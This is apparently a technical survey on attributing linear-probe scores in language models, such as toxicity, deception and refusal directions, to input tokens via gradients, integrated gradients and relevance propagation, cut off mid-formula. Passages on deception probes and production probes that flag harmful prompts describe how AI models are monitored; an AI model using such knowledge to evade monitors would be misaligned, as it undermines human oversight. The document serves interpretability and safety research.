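# Gradient and relevance-propagation attribution of a linear concept direction to input tokens

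## Concept directions, token positions and attribution

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal state and returns one number for a concept such as toxicity, sentiment or truthfulness. Token attribution divides a number produced by a neural network among the words of its input. For example, a toxicity probe might give a high score when applied to a model's state at the final full stop of "My brother is an idiot, and he never listens." A full stop isn't toxic in itself, so the score must depend partly on the earlier words. Token attribution can be used to estimate how much each word contributed.

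The question has some practical importance because probes are now used outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes add little computation because they use internal states that the model computes anyway. But a probe's score alone gives little help to someone who has to review a flagged prompt, or who suspects that the probe is responding to an irrelevant cue.

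Most published attribution work explains the logit, the model's raw score for a candidate next token, rather than a concept direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model processes a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark, then continues the text with the harmless word "removed". Explaining the logit for "removed" accounts for the continuation, but doesn't directly account for how the model came to represent the remark as toxic.

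### How information gets from one token to another

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each word and punctuation mark in the example is one token. The sentence then has eleven: "idiot" is the fifth, the comma the sixth and the full stop the eleventh. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At every position i the model keeps a hidden state hᵢ, and layer l adds two things to it:

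hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + uᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

Here uᵢˡ is the output of the layer's attention block and mᵢˡ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is just the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the blocks below.

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized hidden state xᵢ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

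qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The query at position i and the key at position j determine how much weight the head gives to j:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ / √d)

where d is the length of the query vector and t runs over all positions up to and including i. This is the softmax function. It makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so a larger weight on one token means less for the others. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix:

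head output at i = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The sum again stops at i. Such a head is causal: later tokens can't affect earlier positions.

The MLP takes the state at a single position, after the attention block has added its output, and computes

mᵢ = W_out g(W_in xᵢ′)

where xᵢ′ is that state after normalization and g is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Llama and Qwen models add a multiplicative gate to this formula.

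Layer normalization rescales a state before a block uses it:

Norm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ(h) + β

Here σ(h) is the standard deviation of the entries of h, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ and β are learned vectors. Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square. In both versions the divisor depends on the whole vector, so doubling one contribution to h does not double its effect. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the operation becomes linear, apart from a fixed offset, if the divisor is treated as a constant.

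Softmax, g and normalization are the only nonlinear steps in the computation. Without them, attribution would only require tracking each token's contribution to the output. Elhage and colleagues show this with small models that have no MLPs, leaving normalization aside. They record the attention weights on one run and hold them fixed on a second, which makes the output a linear function of the input tokens. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from how they handle the three nonlinear steps.

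The MLP and the normalization both work on one position at a time, so "idiot" can affect the state at the full stop only through attention. This can take one hop, if a head at position 11 attends to position 5. It can also take two, if a head in an early layer copies something from "idiot" to the comma and a head in a later layer copies it from the comma to the full stop. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a single head whose attention weight is the product A₁₁,₆ × A₆,₅. What the first head writes at the comma can also change the comma's key, and therefore how much the later head attends to the comma as well as what it copies from there.

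Routes through intermediate tokens are common in real models. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) traced how GPT-2 small completes film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was …, I …ed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some heads at the end of the prompt read sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb. Others read it from the last occurrence of "movie", a neutral word where two earlier heads had already collected it. The paper also tested a larger model, from the open Pythia family, on classifying real film reviews as positive or negative. Deleting the sentiment direction from its hidden states removed 76% of its above-chance accuracy, and deleting it only at commas removed 36%. These experiments intervened on a concept direction but measured the model's answer, which depends on logits.

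Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that factual information moves between token positions in similar stages. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those the models completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers.

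By the time the subject's information moved, the state at the subject's last token had changed a great deal. Close to half of the 50 vocabulary items most strongly associated with that state were related to the subject, and early MLPs had supplied most of this related information. Geva and colleagues measured the probability of an output token, not a probe score, but their finding also applies to probe scores because the architecture is the same. The credit assigned to a token covers whatever the model computed from it along the way, including knowledge that is stored in the model's weights and absent from the sentence.

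### The probe and its score

A linear probe consists of a vector w, as long as the hidden state, and a constant b. Its score at a chosen layer and position is the dot product

s = w·h

and the probe outputs "toxic" when s + b exceeds a threshold. The constant doesn't depend on the text, so there is nothing in it to attribute. Geometrically, w is perpendicular to a flat boundary between toxic and harmless states, and s grows as h moves towards the toxic side. That makes w a concept direction. The layer and position where one takes h are the reading position, here the full stop at some middle or late layer. Layers above it play no part in the score.

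Two recipes for w dominate, and both start from hidden states that a model produces on labelled texts. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) comes as close as possible to the labels, 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. The other recipe needs no training at all. It subtracts the average harmless state from the average toxic one:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The choice sometimes makes little difference. Tigges and colleagues computed both vectors for sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 small and found that they point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 99.1%.

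Two methods of computing a concept direction can produce vectors with very different effects on the model. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using difference of means and logistic regression. They added each resulting vector to the model's hidden states while it processed honest transcripts, then asked the model whether the assistant in the transcript had been deceptive. At the strongest setting, the difference-of-means vector moved the model's yes-or-no judgement by 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The logistic-regression vector, calibrated to the same strength, moved it by only 0.13 times that gap, although both probes had perfectly separated held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. So there may be no single deception direction,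 and an attribution explains the score of one particular w.

A probe that Palit and colleagues built for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, suits the sentence about the brother. They took 5,000 toxic sentences and 5,000 detoxified ones from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs each toxic sentence with a polite rewrite on the same topic. At each layer, they recorded the hidden state at the last token, took the difference between the two class means and scaled it to length one. At layer 22, a version of this direction corrected for the spread of the data classified 90.0% of held-out sentences correctly. For attribution, they used the plain difference of means.

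Other toxicity probes use an average over many positions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes one for GPT-2 that uses the last layer's states, averaged over the whole text, and reaches 94% validation accuracy. The probes in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) average over up to 64 tokens that the model generates and leave out the prompt, so they measure the toxicity of the reply. A last-token probe uses only one position, so it is the simplest case for attribution.

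Ferrando and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows a correlation between hidden states and labels, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions. An attribution of s has the same limit, because it explains a measurement of the model's state and not the text the model goes on to write.

### Where the score is high, what wrote it, and what caused it

The easiest way to use a probe is to compute w·hⱼ at every token and colour the text by score. The resulting map shows where the concept is readable, but it doesn't explain the scores. Bajwa and Poesio print such a map for two transcripts in which the assistant's words are identical. Only the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, differs. It tells the assistant to be honest in one transcript and deceptive in the other. The same words get different scores, so the cause must lie in the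 system prompt, which the map leaves uncoloured.

One can also ask which parts of the network wrote the score. Because the residual stream is a sum and the probe is linear, this has an exact answer for the reading position:

s = w·h⁰ + Σ w·u + Σ w·m

with the sums running over all layers up to the one where the probe sits. Each attention term splits further into heads, and each MLP term into neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) uses this kind of projection to follow how each neuron's contribution to a toxicity probe changes during DPO, a fine-tuning method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

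Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, go one step further towards the tokens. Their probes classify the relation between two entities in a sentence, such as parent and child, from the outputs of individual attention heads. A first measure, HeadScore, gives each head its share of the probe's decision. A second, TokenScore, divides that share among the positions from which the head drew its values. For a single head and a single direction w, the share of position j is

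Aᵢⱼ (w·W_O vⱼ)

This only partly answers the question about the insult. In an example with invented numbers, a late head at the full stop gives weight 0.5 to the comma, 0.2 to "idiot" and 0.3 to everything else. If w·W_O vⱼ is 4 for the comma, 5 for "idiot" and 0 elsewhere, the head adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the score through the comma and 0.2 × 5 = 1 through "idiot". By this measure, the comma matters twice as much as the insult. But the comma has no toxicity of its own, and an earlier head put that content there. If all of it came from "idiot", the full 3 points should be attributed to the insult and none to the comma. The insult may also account for the comma's weight of 0.5, if the copied content changed the comma's key.

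Token attribution here means measuring how much each source token, as an input to the model, causally contributed to s at the reading position. The result is a list of eleven numbers for the example sentence, and some methods guarantee that the numbers add up to s. A token's contribution is always measured relative to some alternative input. The score with "idiot" could be compared with the score when the word is deleted, when "genius" replaces it, or when a blank vector replaces its embedding, and the three differences may not agree.

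### Four families of methods

Gradient methods calculate how fast s changes with a token's embedding or an attention weight, then multiply that rate by the embedding or weight. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with s at the reading position and redistributes it backward layer by layer, with special rules for the nonlinear steps, until all of it is assigned to input tokens. Attention knockout, as used by Geva and colleagues, blocks attention between two positions and measures how much the target falls. Norm-based methods score a token by the length of the weighted vector Aᵢⱼ W_O vⱼ that it sends to another position. This score doesn't depend on the vector's direction, so it is the same for toxicity as for any other concept.

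The first three need a target, which can be any single number determined by the model's state. Ferrando and colleagues observe that researchers usually differentiate a logit or a probability. A logit is the dot product of the final normalized state and the candidate token's vector, so replacing it with w·h takes a small change in the code, though this doesn't guarantee good results. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes an attempt with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The target was the similarity between two activations in an internal subspace, rather than a logit or a probe score. The attribution scores were usually concentrated on the most recent token, and the paper advises caution in using them.

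## What number is explained when the target is a concept direction

### From a logit to a probe score

As a formula, the logit of a candidate next token y is

z_y = u_y · Norm(h)

Here h is the hidden state at the last position after the top layer, and u_y is the token's unembedding vector. The model stores one such vector for each token in its vocabulary. The token's logit has the same form as a probe score, except that the direction represents a token rather than a concept.

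Methods that work backward start from the derivative of the target with respect to this state, then use the chain rule to carry it down through the layers. The starting vector is u_y at the top of the network for a logit, and w at the reading position in the probe's layer for a probe score. Below the probe's layer, the backward pass uses the same weights, activations and rules in both cases.

Layers above the probe and positions after the reading position don't affect the attribution, because they can't change s. If "Sorry, that was unkind" followed the sentence about the brother, those words would get no attribution for the score at the first full stop, however much they changed the model's reply.

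It is easy to start from the wrong vector. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to predict whether it would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. The stored states for the top layer had already gone through the final normalization. The probe's w belongs to those normalized states, and attaching it to the state before normalization would explain a different number. Kazei also standardized each coordinate and compressed the states to 16 principal components before fitting, so the fitted vector w had 16 entries while a hidden state has 2,048. Converting back gives

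(w_raw)ᵢ = (Vᵀw)ᵢ / σᵢ

where V holds the principal components and σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. This w_raw is the gradient of the probe score with respect to the stored state, so it is the right vector to start from.

The choice of target affects attribution quality even among output targets. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to explain a single logit, the whole next-token distribution, and the model's uncertainty. They tested the attributions by removing tokens, using six models and two datasets. The methods for the distribution and for uncertainty beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. All three targets describe the model's output, so the result does not measure how well attribution would work for a concept direction.

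### What made the concept present, and what the concept did

In the example from Palit and colleagues, the model continues a harassment report with "removed". Attribution can start from the toxicity score to find which words made the state toxic. It can also start from the logit for "removed" and keep only the credit that passes through the toxicity direction, to find which words affected the output through toxicity. The two methods are easy to confuse because both produce a heatmap of the prompt with "toxicity" in its title.

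Palit and colleagues start from the score, in a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts from the output. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers, as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. If a unit j has the value zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the contribution from unit i below, then ordinary LRP divides the relevance Rⱼ in proportion:

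Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

CRP applies the same rule, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of all units to zero except those that encode the concept. For example, starting at the class "dog" and keeping only a channel that responds to fur gives a map of the fur that contributed to "dog". The sum of the map measures how much the fur contributed.

A concept direction isn't a single unit, but gradients allow a similar calculation. Let g be the gradient of the logit with respect to the state at the reading position. The part of g that lies along w is (g·w / ‖w‖²) w. Sending only this part backward gives, for gradient×input,

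credit of token j for the logit by way of w = k × credit of token j for s, where k = g·w / ‖w‖²

To a first approximation, the logit rises by k when the state moves far enough along w to raise s by one. This factor is the same for every token, so at a single reading position the two heatmaps have identical proportions and can differ only in size and sign. If the model doesn't use the direction to choose its next word, k is near zero and the output-conditioned map is nearly blank, even when the concept is clearly present. The same reasoning applies to a single unit under the LRP rule above, because the proportions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ don't depend on how much relevance the unit receives.

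The heatmaps differ in shape when the concept is present at several positions. For example, toxicity might be readable at both the comma and the full stop, while the logit depends only on the comma. The output-conditioned map is then the sum of one map per position, each with its own k, and differs from the map of the score at the full stop. This is usual in image classifiers, where one channel covers every location in the image.

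A strong activation doesn't imply a strong effect on the output. Achtibat and colleagues found that a channel did not always matter to the prediction for the images that activated it most. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026), a genomics paper, uses both activations and CRP scores to study a network that predicts DNA activity in different cell types. Activations characterize what a unit detects, while CRP scores also reflect how the rest of the network uses that unit for each cell type. Both papers study single units or channels, not probe directions.

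The score s is the right starting point for reviewing a prompt that a probe has flagged, because the flag depends on s and not on later layers. A reviewer who wants to explain why the model refused or complied needs the output-conditioned version.

### Raw scores, probabilities and averages

One can write the target in several ways, even after choosing the score. The table lists the vector that starts the backward pass for each. A hat marks a vector scaled to length one, p is the probability the probe assigns, and θ is the angle between w and h.

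| Target | Starting vector |
|---|---|
| Raw score, w·h | w |
| Score with bias, w·h + b | w |
| Sigmoid probability, p | p(1 − p) w |
| Cosine of w and h | (ŵ − cos θ ĥ) / ‖h‖ |
| Score minus the dataset mean | w |
| Score difference between two prompts | w in one run, −w in the other |
| Mean score over T positions | w / T at every position |
| Highest score over positions | w at the highest-scoring position only |

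The bias and the dataset mean are constants, so subtracting them does not change the gradient. This is a problem because raw scores have no natural zero. In one experiment by Palit and colleagues, the toxicity score on unmodified prompts was about 102.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B, mostly because the two models' hidden states differ in scale.

Suppose the sentence about the brother scores 12 and the dataset average is 10. A method that distributes all 12 points mostly explains what all inputs share. It might give 7 points to the full stop, 3 to "idiot" and 2 to the other nine tokens combined. In an average sentence of the same form, the full stop might get 7 points, the word in the position of "idiot" 0.5 and the rest 2.5. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first leaves 0 for the full stop, 2.5 for "idiot" and −0.5 for the rest, a total of 2. "Idiot" therefore accounts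 for 25% of the raw score and 125% of the excess over the average.

To have this effect, the subtraction has to happen token by token, or inside the vectors that the method multiplies by the gradient. Subtracting 10 from the total before distributing it only divides every token's share by six, because a relevance method then starts with 2 instead of 12. The full stop still gets more than half.

Token-by-token subtraction needs a counterpart for each token, so it requires a contrasting prompt rather than a dataset of unrelated sentences. "My brother is an angel, and he never listens" differs from the original only in its fifth token, so that substitution causes the whole difference in score. Subtracting the two gradient×input maps may still leave some credit on "listens", because its gradient differs between the two runs. Integrated gradients with the "angel" sentence as the baseline gives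 the entire difference to the fifth token, since the other ten embeddings don't change. A contrast also narrows the question, so with "fool" in place of "angel", the difference would cover only what makes "idiot" worse than "fool".

One can also centre relevance across targets. The genomics paper subtracts each unit's average relevance over all cell types from its relevance for each one, which removes what the cell types have in common. Subtracting the average of maps for several other concepts from a toxicity map would work similarly, if the directions had comparable scales.

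The sigmoid adds another problem because it is nearly flat when the probe is confident. Its slope, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when the score with bias is 0 and about 0.000045 when it is 10. The slope scales all gradient×input values within a text by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But comparisons between texts become misleading, because the most clearly toxic texts get the smallest attributions. Deletion tests are also affected. If a text contains two insults worth 3 points each and the score with bias is 10, deleting one insult lowers the score to 7 but the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9991, so neither insult seems to matter. Explaining the score with bias avoids the flat region and, for a logistic probe, keeps a probabilistic meaning, because that score is the log-odds.

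Researchers often use the cosine to compare states of different lengths, but as a target it penalizes tokens for adding unrelated content. For example, suppose the state is h = (3, 4), the direction is w = (1, 0), and one token supplied the 3 while another supplied the 4. The raw score s is 3, all of it from the first token. The cosine is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the tokens get 0.384 and −0.384. The second token gets a negative value although it added nothing along w. The two values always sum to zero because lengthening h doesn't change its angle to w, which makes the gradient of the cosine perpendicular to h. Dividing s by the length of h on the actual run, and treating that length as a constant, avoids this penalty.

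Pooling the score over positions favours early tokens. Suppose that each of the eleven tokens adds 1 to the score at its own position and at every later one. In the mean score, "My" gets 11/11 = 1, "idiot" gets 7/11 = 0.64 and the full stop gets 1/11 = 0.09. These values may describe the mean fairly, but they partly reflect word order. Taking the highest score instead makes the result depend on a single position, which a small edit can change.

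There is some evidence about how pooling affects the probe. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, last-token scores separated the classes better than the highest score over tokens. They did not compare token attributions.

### Regression weights and mean differences

The choice of w can change the heatmap more than any of these adjustments can. Logistic regression fits weights to separate the classes, and the best weights may be nonzero on coordinates that carry no information about the concept.

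*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses brain recordings to explain the problem. Suppose that one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are w = (1, −1). The heartbeat sensor gets an equally large weight, although it records none of the brain signal. In another example, the class averages differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier uses weights proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice as much weight as the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

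Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the trace that the signal leaves in the data. For a single linear readout, the pattern is

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. It is proportional to (1, 0) in both examples, which correctly picks out the first channel. With two classes, the pattern is simply the difference between the class means. So the two standard recipes for a concept direction estimate different things: logistic regression gives a filter, and the mean difference gives a pattern.

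Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested this on concept directions in image classifiers. They inserted known concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and obtained the true direction from pairs of images with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were, although the weights separated the two groups of images better.

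Sadeghi and Becker found a similar trade-off in language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied w continuously from the mean difference towards a filter that corrects for the spread within each class. Near the filter end, a random example of the concept outscored a random counterexample 96–98% of the time. At the mean difference, this fell to 60–89%. But for truthfulness, adding the best filter to the hidden states changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as adding the mean difference, when both disrupted unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best filter worked about as well as the mean difference.

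For a linear model, gradients and LRP reduce to the weight vector (the filter), as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out, so they give importance to features like the heartbeat sensor. Methods that remove features have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a two-feature classifier and shows that deleting the noise-only feature increases the error whenever the features are correlated. In the same classifier, the pattern gives that feature zero importance.

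Whether this is a mistake depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes influence on a model's decision from a statistical relation to the label. The heartbeat sensor influences the decision but has no statistical relation to the label. An attribution of s measures influence on s, so it should include a noise correction, but a reader would be wrong to assume that the highlighted words are the toxic ones.

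These results concern the coordinates of a vector, and they don't carry over exactly to tokens, because one token can affect many coordinates. Suppose that the first coordinate of h holds toxicity plus topic and the second holds topic alone. "Idiot" adds 3 to the first coordinate, and "brother" adds 2 to both because it brings in the topic of family. With the filter (1, −1), "idiot" gets 3 and "brother" gets 2 − 2 = 0, so the heatmap doesn't show that the filter subtracted the topic. With the pattern (1, 0), "brother" gets a toxicity score of 2 even though it isn't toxic.

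The filter does worse if different tokens supply the noise and the correction. If "brother" adds 2 only to the first coordinate and "listens" adds 2 only to the second, they get scores of +2 and −2, though neither word is toxic or polite. Haufe and colleagues describe an analogous case in time, in which a classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus may put a large weight on the interval before it, when nothing had happened yet. Still, the mean difference isn't automatically safer for token heatmaps. It better estimates how the concept appears in the state, but its score w·h also includes everything else that varies along that direction.

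Kazei's November 2026 study shows how much a probe direction and a mean-difference direction can differ in a language model. It used the model's state at the last prompt token for 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had either refused (147) or answered wrongly (402). Kazei passed each direction through the model's output matrix to see which next tokens scored highest. For the probe, the top ten were all forms of "as", including Chinese equivalents. The model's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe tracked the opening words of a refusal. The mean difference had a cosine of only 0.46 with the probe, an angle of 63 degrees. Its top tokens also included "as", but alongside words such as "current", "currently" and "present", and Kazei concludes that it had picked up topic and recency. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training cutoff,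 whereas the wrong answers included older topics. Restricting the comparison to recent questions lowered the cosine further, to 0.36.

An intervention supports the view that the probe detects opening words. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added a large multiple of a probe direction, fitted on the recent questions, to the model's state. The model then began 97% of its answers with a refusal phrase, but only 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer.

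Kazei didn't attribute either score to the words of the question, so the effect on heatmaps is a prediction. The mean-difference heatmap should assign more attribution to words that mark a question as recent, such as "2024", whether or not they lead to a refusal. The probe heatmap should highlight whatever makes the model begin its answer with "As", which may well include "2024" too. Labelling either heatmap "refusal" would be somewhat misleading.

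Matched data can reduce the problem. Palit and colleagues built their toxicity direction from toxic sentences and polite rewrites on the same topics, so topic should largely cancel in the mean difference. Computing the heatmap for both kinds of w also helps, because words that get credit from both are safer to interpret than words that get credit from only one. A negative value under regression weights may be a noise correction instead of evidence against the concept.

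The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, few of them active at once. Each feature has an encoder that computes its activation and a decoder vector that writes it back into the state. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that the encoder acts as a filter and the decoder as a pattern. A backward pass meant to explain why a feature became active should therefore start from the activation the encoder computes, because using the decoder vector as w explains a different number.

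### Embeddings or later states as sources

The remaining choice is where the backward pass ends. It can assign credit to the input embeddings or to the hidden states of earlier positions at some middle layer.

The late attention head drew 2 points from the comma and 1 from "idiot". If the sources are the embeddings, "idiot" gets all 3 points, because the comma's content came from "idiot". If the sources are the hidden states between the two attention steps, the comma gets 2 and "idiot" gets 1. Both answers are correct, since the first traces the score back to the text and the second shows where the information was stored at that depth.

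Using a later source layer shifts credit towards the reading position. At the probe's own layer, the derivative of s is w at the full stop and zero everywhere else, so the full stop gets the entire score. A heatmap from a late source layer may therefore look as if only the last token mattered, because attention had already moved the information there.

Input embeddings are a good choice for a reviewer who wants to know which words in a prompt raised the score, and their results are the easiest to compare with deleting words. But the gradient then has to pass through every nonlinear step between the embeddings and the probe, which gives a linear approximation more chances to fail. Using middle-layer states as the source shortens this path and separates a word from what the model has added to it. In experiments by Geva and colleagues, early MLPs added related facts to the state at a subject's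 last token before attention moved any of that information. Attribution to embeddings credits those facts to the words of the subject's name, while attribution to middle-layer states credits them to the position where they accumulated.

The centring problem also arises when the sources are middle-layer hidden states, because these states can share a large component. Multiplying the full state by the gradient includes this component in the credit at every position. Subtracting the layer's mean state first removes it, so each position's credit then reflects how its state differs from the mean.

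A single backward pass computes values for all intermediate layers, as Achtibat and colleagues note for LRP, so it can fill a grid of positions by layers without choosing one layer in advance. In the example, the relevance would be on "idiot" in the lowest rows, partly on the comma in the middle rows, and on the full stop in the top rows. If relevance is conserved, every row has the same total, so a drop at one position must be matched by a gain elsewhere. Gradient×input doesn't guarantee this, so a change between its rows may also come from the nonlinear steps between layers.

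## Gradients and integrated gradients of a probe score

### One backward pass for all tokens

Let xⱼ be the vector of source token j, which can be its embedding or its state at some lower layer. The hidden state h at the reading position depends on all of these vectors. Its rate of change with respect to one of them is a matrix, the Jacobian:

Jⱼ = ∂h / ∂xⱼ

The entry in row a and column b is the rate at which coordinate a of h changes with coordinate b of xⱼ. Since s = w·h and w is constant, the chain rule gives

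∇ⱼs = Jⱼᵀ w

This is a vector-Jacobian product, and it has one entry for each coordinate of xⱼ.

Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per coordinate of h, or 2,048 passes for Qwen3-1.7B, but computing its product with w takes only one. The layers below the probe run in sequence, so the full Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of each layer. The backward pass multiplies w by the top layer's Jacobian, then multiplies the resulting vector by the next layer's, and so on down, without storing the full matrix.

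The same pass covers every token. It begins with w at the full stop and zeros at all other positions. Each attention block spreads the gradient to the positions that supplied its input, and at the bottom every token has its own vector ∇ⱼs. For a single head at position i, the gradient that reaches the normalized state at an earlier position j is

Aᵢⱼ W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ g + Aᵢⱼ (cⱼ − c̄) W_Kᵀ qᵢ / √d

Here g is the gradient at the head's output, which is w if nothing lies between the head and the probe. cⱼ = g·W_O vⱼ is what j would contribute at an attention weight of one, and c̄ is the attention-weighted average of the cⱼ. The first term accounts for the content that the head copies from j, and the second for j's key, which affects how much attention j gets.

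An implementation uses w·h as the loss and differentiates it with respect to the embeddings. Liu and colleagues timed one example, in which the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds. Leave-one-out, by contrast, needs a new forward pass for every token.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues use the length of such a product as a token's score:

Influenceⱼ = ‖Jⱼᵀ v‖

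Their Jacobian describes the model's final normalized state, and v can be any direction there. Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of a chosen token. Fisher Scope uses the direction along which a small change in the final state most alters the next-token probabilities p. That direction is the top eigenvector of

F = Uᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) U

where the rows of U are the unembedding vectors. Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final state itself, because a longer state makes the distribution more sharply peaked.

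To explain a probe, w would serve as v at the probe's own layer. The paper allows any direction but tests no probe. Its closest method to a probe is Semantic Scope, whose direction doesn't depend on the text. Semantic Scope was not clearly better than gradient×input, as each had the higher average score in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The advantage of the other two methods therefore seems to come from explaining a broader target, and a probe score is a narrow one. The margins were also small. For Llama-3.2 1B on narrative passages, removing the top-ranked tokens lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.30 for Semantic Scope and 1.28 for gradient×input, compared with 0.26 for random tokens.

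*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives some evidence that the gradient of a probe's prediction works as a steering direction. The paper computes this gradient with respect to an internal state by carrying the probe direction back through the part of a robot-control model that outputs actions. The experiment changed internal states, so it doesn't test how well the gradient divides a score among input tokens.

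### Sensitivity and signed contributions

The gradient norm ‖∇ⱼs‖ measures how sensitive the score s is to xⱼ. To first order, changing xⱼ by a small vector δ changes the score by δ·∇ⱼs. If δ has length at most ε, the largest possible increase is ε‖∇ⱼs‖, which occurs when δ has length ε and points along the gradient. The norm is therefore the largest change in s that a small edit could cause, per unit of edit length. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the toxicity score.

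Gradient×input is the dot product xⱼ·∇ⱼs, which has a sign. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero:

s(x) − s(x with xⱼ = 0) ≈ xⱼ·∇ⱼs

For example, suppose three tokens all have the gradient (3, 4), so each has a gradient norm of 5. If their embeddings are (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (4, −3), their gradient×input values are 2, −2 and 0. By this estimate, the third token contributes nothing, although a small change to its embedding could still change the score.

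Some papers use the name gradient×input for a different quantity. Liu and colleagues multiply the gradient and the embedding entry by entry, then take the length of the result instead of the sum of its entries. For the gradient (3, 4) and the embedding (4, −3), the products are 12 and −12, so the sum is 0 but the length is about 17. Their comparison of gradient×input with Semantic Scope is therefore between two unsigned scores and doesn't show how well the signed version works.

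The signed version is also useful for probes because it is linear in w. If w = w₁ + w₂, the maps for w₁ and w₂ add up exactly to the map for w. For example, you can split a logistic-regression direction into a part along the mean difference and a remainder, then make a map for each. The second map shows which words get attribution through the remainder, including any noise correction. Gradient norms don't add this way. If two directions have gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4) at a token, each gives it a norm of 5, but their sum gives it a norm of 0.

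### Where the local gradient misleads

A gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the actual input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, illustrates this limitation with the function 1 − max(1 − x, 0). The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

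A capped sum of two inputs has the same problem:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

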